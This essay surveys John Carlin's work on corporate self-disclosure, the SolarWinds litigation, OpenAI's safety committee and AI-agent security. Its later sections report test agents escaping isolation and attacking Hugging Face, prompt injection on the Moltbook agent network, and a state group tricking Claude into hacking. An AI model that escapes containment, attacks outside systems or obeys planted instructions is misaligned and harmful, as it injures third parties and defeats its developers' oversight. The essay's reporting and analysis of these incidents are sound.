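In October 2016, Carlin's last month as its head, the National Security Division published the Justice Department's *Guidance Regarding Voluntary Self-Disclosures, Cooperation, and Remediation* (2016). It covered willful violations of export controls and sanctions, meaning that the people involved knew they were breaking the law, even if they could not have named the rule. To earn credit, a company had to do several things:

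1. It had to come forward before an investigation or public exposure was imminent, and reasonably soon after learning of the offense.
2. It had to hand over all the relevant facts it knew, including facts about the employees responsible.
3. It had to cooperate fully, which included volunteering evidence nobody had asked for.
4. It had to fix the weaknesses that had allowed the violation and discipline those responsible.

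In return, the company might receive a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors bring no charges as long as it keeps its promises. It might also get a smaller fine and avoid an outside monitor. Sales to terrorists, exports for weapons of mass destruction or the knowing involvement of senior managers could lead to harsher treatment. A company that stayed silent until investigators found the violation could still get some credit for cooperating, but would rarely get a non-prosecution agreement. The guidance did not apply to banks, and other companies could refuse the offer.

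Carlin joked in 2021 that his division had stolen the idea from the department's Criminal Division. He presented the German software company SAP as proof that it worked. SAP had reported that its software was reaching users in Iran, and it spent more than $27 million fixing its controls. In April 2021 it became the first company to receive a non-prosecution agreement through the program. It gave up the money it had made from the violations but paid no criminal fine. The agreement shows that the offer was real, but one agreement in the first four and a half years doesn't show that many companies found it attractive.

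The incentive to confess also depends on the risk of getting caught. Carlin said the department had about 150 open investigations into sanctions and export violations, roughly 70 percent of them involving Iran, China, Russia or North Korea. "Prosecution is not success," he told the lawyers, applying to corporate crime the view he had taken of terrorism. He still wanted prosecutors to bring difficult cases without fear of losing, and he warned companies that breaking their agreements could bring worse punishment than the original offense.

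Bloomberg Law's *Ex-MoFo Partner Carlin to Leave Senior Justice Department Role* (2022) described Carlin as the official who oversaw corporate-crime enforcement under Monaco. His role in the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine is less clear. Attorney General Merrick Garland launched Task Force KleptoCapture in March 2022 to enforce the new sanctions and export restrictions, and Carlin's firm, Paul, Weiss, says he advised Garland and Monaco on task forces of this kind.

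Carlin's successors made the later changes. Marshall Miller already held Carlin's former post when he spoke about Monaco's wider revision of corporate enforcement in *Principal Associate Deputy Attorney General Marshall Miller Delivers Live Keynote Address*. The division revised its self-disclosure policy in March 2023 and again in March 2024, according to Baker McKenzie. On March 10, 2026, the department replaced it with a single policy for all its criminal divisions, as Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026) reported in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control* explains that prosecutors will now normally decline the case if a company meets every condition, whereas the old policy promised a non-prosecution agreement. Decisions to decline had been rare, and Corporate Compliance Insights described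 one as only the second under the division's policy.

### Representing Sandvine

Since leaving government, Carlin has worked on the companies' side of such negotiations. In February 2024 the Commerce Department put Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Officials said that foreign governments had used Sandvine's products to censor the web and target dissidents. Sandvine hired Paul, Weiss, and Carlin and fellow partner Robert Britton led the team that helped the company plan reforms and argued its case to officials, according to Paul, Weiss' *Sandvine Removed From Commerce Department's Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*.

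The department removed Sandvine from the Entity List in October. By then the company had changed its leadership, left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). The digital-rights group Access Now welcomed the reforms in *Proceed with caution* (2024) but warned that nobody yet knew whether they would last. Sandvine made these changes after the government penalized it, which is some evidence that pressure can change a company's behavior when an invitation does not.

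### Would companies do enough without compulsion?

Carlin's bargain relies heavily on companies choosing to take part, and a company may have good reasons to refuse. If it reports an intrusion, it bears the legal and commercial risk while other companies get much of the benefit of the warning. Companies also have too little incentive to spend on security, because customers bear part of the harm from a breach. Unless the law compels them, companies will therefore tend to report and invest less than the public needs. Carlin's own mafia comparison fits this problem well, and in 2014 he hoped the problem would ease as more victims came forward and emboldened the rest.

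The argument reached federal court in a case against SolarWinds, a software company whose products many government agencies used. Russian-backed hackers had broken into the company and used its products to spy on its customers. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors by hiding poor security and growing risks. The SEC had never before sued a company over allegedly inadequate cybersecurity disclosures, or named a security chief as a defendant in such a case.

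In February 2024 Carlin's firm filed a brief for 21 former officials. The group included Chris Krebs, the former head of the government's cybersecurity agency, and Chris Inglis, the former national cyber director, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-US Cyber, Intelligence Leaders Rally Behind SolarWinds* (2024). Carlin was both a member of the group and one of its lawyers. The officials argued that companies help the government most when they share information during a crisis, before they know all the facts. According to Paul, Weiss's (2024) summary, they warned that a company's lawyers will advise it to wait if regulators can later treat its early reports as facts it should have told investors, and that even a short delay can weaken the government's response.

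Carlin said this was already happening. In Paul, Weiss' *SEC's SolarWinds Action Already Having Chilling Effect on Voluntary Cyber Disclosures* (2024), he said some clients had rejected his advice to share information because they were "afraid of it being used against them later". He also warned that disclosing details publicly too soon could damage an investigation and show other attackers where a company was weak. Carlin was well placed to hear such fears, since his clients include companies hit by ransomware. But those clients also benefit if regulators hold back, and outsiders cannot check how common the refusals were.

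His reply deals better with reporting attacks than with investing in security. A confidential call to the FBI can help catch an attacker, but customers and investors don't learn from it whether the company had neglected its security for years. Liability for misleading them is one of the few outside pressures on a company to spend more on security before an attack.

The court dismissed most of the SEC's claims in July 2024, leaving a narrow set of fraud claims over certain security disclosures, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the remaining claims and gave up the right to bring them again. It said the decision was an exercise of its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy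 G. Brown* (2025). Carlin's side got the result it wanted, but the SEC did not endorse his argument.

### Protection for sharing and duties to report

Congress has tried both encouraging and compelling companies to share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack in the approved way. Congress let it lapse on September 30, 2025, and in November revived it only until January 30, 2026. Such short renewals weaken the incentive to share, because a company cannot build a long-term program on protection that may soon expire.

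In a March 2022 law, Congress ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules. The law also limits how regulators and plaintiffs can use the reports, so it meets much of the concern in the SolarWinds brief without letting companies decide whether to report. SEC rules from 2023 separately require publicly traded companies to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors.

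### Companies as attackers on the government's behalf

A presidential memorandum in the summer of 2026 set out a much more active role for companies. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a planned program in which approved companies would spy on and disrupt foreign cybercriminal groups under federal control. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

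The program can target a group unless it is an institutional part of a foreign government or works wholly under the direction of one. Intelligence agencies have to show that connection; otherwise, the program treats the group as criminal. This rule is risky because gangs and intelligence services can overlap, as they did in the GameOver Zeus case. A company that attacked a similar gang could end up in a confrontation with Russia.

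The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, which can carry out a long operation with little human direction. Just Security argues that an agent that escaped its operators' control could hit the wrong target or provoke a military response. It recommends testing agents on simulated networks first, giving operators a way to shut them down, and limiting targets to groups where the benefit clearly outweighs those risks.

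## What did Carlin do for OpenAI, and what does he say about AI?

Carlin advised OpenAI as an outside expert in 2024, when the company was setting up a board committee to oversee the safety and security of its models. He was never a member of the committee. In March and April 2026, he spoke publicly about AI and security, mainly about attackers who take over AI agents or use AI to break into systems.

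### An outside adviser

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, after the team's two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, criticized the company for letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products", according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board* (2024).

On May 28, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, led the committee, which also included five senior employees. Its first task was to evaluate and develop the company's safety processes over 90 days, then make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI said it would "retain and consult" other experts to support this work, including two former officials, Carlin and Rob Joyce. Joyce had been the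 National Security Agency's cybersecurity director and was already advising OpenAI on security.

Paul, Weiss lists OpenAI among Carlin's clients and describes his work as giving cybersecurity advice and "developing recommendations" for the new committee. That could mean he proposed ideas to the committee or helped write what it sent to the board. Because the listed client is OpenAI, whose practices the committee was reviewing, he was a paid adviser rather than an independent inspector.

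### What the committee recommended

In September 2024, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* that it was adopting the committee's recommendations, which covered five areas. The firmest changes concerned the committee itself. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of US Cyber Command who had joined in June. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It would also approve a single safety framework with defined criteria for launching a model.

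On security, OpenAI said it was dividing up internal information more strictly and hiring more people to watch its systems around the clock. It was also considering a center where AI companies could share intelligence about threats. Its remaining commitments were looser, such as to "look for more ways" to explain its safety work and "explore more opportunities" for independent testing, though it had already reached research agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.

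No public record shows which of these ideas came from Carlin, if any did. The sharing center resembles the cooperation he had long urged companies to adopt, but other industries already had such centers, and Joyce or Nakasone could just as easily have suggested it.

### How independent is the committee?

The first version of the committee had an obvious weakness, because all nine members were directors or senior employees of OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects*, 2024). Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out that Altman was helping to lead it only weeks after dismantling the earlier safety team. The September changes answered much of this criticism. Altman left the committee (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, 2024), and no employees were on the new list of members.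 However, the members were still directors of the company they were overseeing.

The committee gained a firmer legal footing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized itself. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the change, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return for their not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main ones that concern the committee:

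- It belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may attend the for-profit board's meetings but may not be a member of that board.
- Its members may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, and must disregard investors' returns.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release to go ahead.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders accept or reject them. The committee oversees those decisions, so it depends heavily on what the company tells it.

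There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that it could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had done so. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's reorganization, reported this testimony and called it encouraging, though OpenAI has not explained which models were involved or why.

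The campaign was otherwise skeptical. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, had told O'Brien a year earlier that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Not For Private Gain also objected that every nonprofit director except Kolter was on the for-profit board too.

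Its main example was an attack that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. During internal tests, about 1,200 of the company's AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. They ran programs on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. The incident is strong evidence that the company's controls were poor. It is weaker evidence against the committee, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation.

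In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He is a non-voting observer on the for-profit board. His appointment appears to satisfy a condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors should not sit on the for-profit board. If the other members have stayed, the committee now consists of Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano.

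In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge the companies by behavior and results that can be checked.

Such checks are still limited. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing outside assessors inside the company, starting with four organizations named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This goes well beyond its vague 2024 promise of independent testing. But Altman had said outsiders would get "employee level" access, and the trial program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A month earlier, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired appealed to the committee, among other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot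 make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If they are right, that fear would also hurt the committee, because part-time directors have few ways to learn what managers have left out other than hearing it from employees.

### Carlin on AI agents

Carlin was discussing AI in public before he advised OpenAI. In May 2023 he guest-hosted a podcast and interviewed Chris Inglis, the first national cyber director, about AI and national security. Paul, Weiss' notice, *John Carlin Guest Hosts CAFÉ Insider Podcast Episode on AI Risks* (2023), lists the topics but quotes neither man, so it is evidence only of Carlin's interest in the subject.

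Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025) is a client memo that lists Carlin as one of four lawyers to contact but does not name him as an author. It describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, the AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, by presenting the work as a security company's test of defenses. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in an attack on about 30 organizations, and the hackers broke into a few of them. The firm advised AI developers to expect more contact with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and other companies to use AI in their own defense.

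Carlin gave his own views at length in Paul, Weiss' *Moltbook, Part 2*, an episode of the firm's podcast from March 5, 2026. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Its creator said he had not written a line of the site's code himself, leaving that to an AI tool. Carlin thinks code produced this way tends to lack the basic protections that an experienced programmer would include. The security company Wiz soon found a serious flaw, and Carlin explained how the damage could spread:

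1. The site's code exposed an API key, a string of characters that a program presents to prove it has permission to use a service. Anyone who copied the key could read and change data across the whole of Moltbook.
2. The data included private messages between agents. Some users had given their agents keys to other services, including OpenAI's, and those keys appeared in the messages as plain text.
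3. An attacker who found such a key could use the other service in the owner's name, although that service had nothing to do with Moltbook and might have had no flaw of its own.

Permission to change posts also made prompt injection possible. An attacker could add instructions to a post, perhaps hidden from human readers, for any agent that read it to ignore its user and do something harmful. An agent that obeyed might repost the instructions, where other agents would read them. Wiz also found that humans could post as if they were agents. Carlin saw this as a problem of attribution, without which, he said, "you're flying blind". An investigator could not tell whether an agent had acted on its own, on its owner's orders or on an attacker's.

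### Botnets and WannaCry

Carlin compared Moltbook to a botnet like the one Iranian hackers used against American banks. He said an attacker on Moltbook would not need to hack any computers. An account and some automated scripts might be enough to direct many agents, each more capable than a hijacked home computer.

The botnet comparison captures the scale of the risk but probably makes an attack sound easier than it is. An attacker who opens a thousand accounts controls only the agents he runs himself. To use other people's agents, he has to plant instructions that they will follow. A computer in a botnet runs whatever code it receives, but some agents will refuse the instructions or lack the permissions to carry them out.

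Carlin also compared AI agents to WannaCry, ransomware that he attributed to hackers linked to North Korea. It spread from system to system without human help and disrupted thousands of companies. Carlin said analysts had concluded that it was an experimental tool that escaped. He thought an agent could behave similarly, since agents are built to carry an instruction from one system to the next on their own.

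Neither disaster happened on Moltbook, whose team fixed the flaw quickly after Wiz reported it. Four months later, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. The attack resembled Carlin's picture of many agents acting together, and like his account of WannaCry, it began with an experiment that got out. But no criminal or foreign government had planted the instructions. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. Carlin's warnings in March were about malicious people exploiting agents, the threat he had spent his career on, and did not cover agents that break out during a developer's own tests.

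Carlin advised against connecting an agent to a platform like Moltbook until the platform could verify who its users were, control what each could do and store credentials safely. He said anyone determined to experiment should use a separate computer with no link to their other systems, as researchers do when they explore the dark web. He also said companies should warn their employees about the risks and block such sites on work devices. He denied that he was opposing new technology and called his approach "sequencing innovation responsibly".

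This is sensible advice for a household or an ordinary company, but it is harder to apply in an AI laboratory, where isolation has to hold against the system being tested. OpenAI had isolated its agents, and they got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

### Mythos and the companies that cannot patch

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted the model's release to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. Carlin commented twice that month. Paul, Weiss had listed OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, as his client.

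Skilled hackers are scarce, so they have had reason to concentrate on valuable targets, and many small companies have been safe because they were not worth the effort. In Paul, Weiss' *John Carlin Discusses Anthropic’s Mythos with Cybersecurity Law Report* (2026), Carlin warned that a tool like Mythos would make attacks so easy that criminals would no longer have to choose among targets and could attack "thousands and thousands of points at once".

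Many of those targets would have no good defense. Patches, the usual fix for software flaws, help only if the manufacturer still writes them and the owner installs them. Carlin expected Mythos to reveal how much equipment is too old to patch, which leaves owners to replace or disconnect it. Large companies can pay for that, but he asked on CNBC how "mom and pop" businesses would get new systems in time, according to Paul, Weiss' *New Cybersecurity Framework Necessary to Combat AI-Driven Attacks, John Carlin Tells CNBC* (2026). He called for a new framework for fixing flaws on a large scale, but the firm's account includes no proposal for who would run or pay for it.

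Others gave similar warnings. Two weeks before the Mythos announcement, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, all prominent in cybersecurity, warned that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, as Otto (2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. In April, Vice President JD Vance told AI executives that he feared for small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026).

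For old equipment, a model's ability to exploit flaws matters more than its ability to find them, because attackers can use known flaws that nobody will repair. Mythos could both find and exploit flaws, and according to CSIS it combined several into sophisticated attacks. The restriction on access to such models was brief. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

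Patching quickly can have its own risks. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies found no sign that the outages were connected or that hackers had caused them. But the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried patching, at a time when many organizations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026) discussed the wider problem of how fast AI now finds such flaws. One outage is thin evidence, but it suggests that any framework for fixing flaws at scale would need to include testing the fixes, which small companies would struggle to do themselves.

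Some experts doubt that the problem is as new as Carlin's call for a new framework implies. Starks (2026), in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, quoted the current national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that AI had exposed long-standing weaknesses rather than created new ones. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported experts' view that familiar security measures can largely control the risks. Carlin's advice on Moltbook consisted of such measures, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. It mostly concerns companies that have never managed to take them, and his question about time and money still needs an answer for those companies.

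### Regulation and model weights

Carlin has said little about regulating AI. On the Moltbook podcast he predicted that regulators might look more closely at the security of platforms that host agents, but he did not say whether he would welcome this. He put more weight on researchers publishing flaws, which he hoped would push developers to build in security from the start. That pressure worked on Moltbook after the flaw became known. It is less likely to make a new platform check identities before it opens, because easy sign-up helps a social network grow.

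Carlin argued in the SolarWinds brief that fear of regulators discourages companies from sharing information. This doesn't show what he thinks about security rules for AI, because a government could protect companies that report attacks and still require them to secure their agents. OpenAI, which he used to advise, has taken a clearer position. In October 2026, it called on governments to require AI developers, the services that host models and the organizations that use them to secure the systems they control.

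Carlin also appears to have made no public statement on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. Silicon UK quoted OpenAI in 2024 as calling the security of its weights central to its mission, and Kolter listed model weights among his committee's concerns in 2025. If a foreign state stole weights to benefit its own companies, the theft would fit Carlin's definition of economic espionage.
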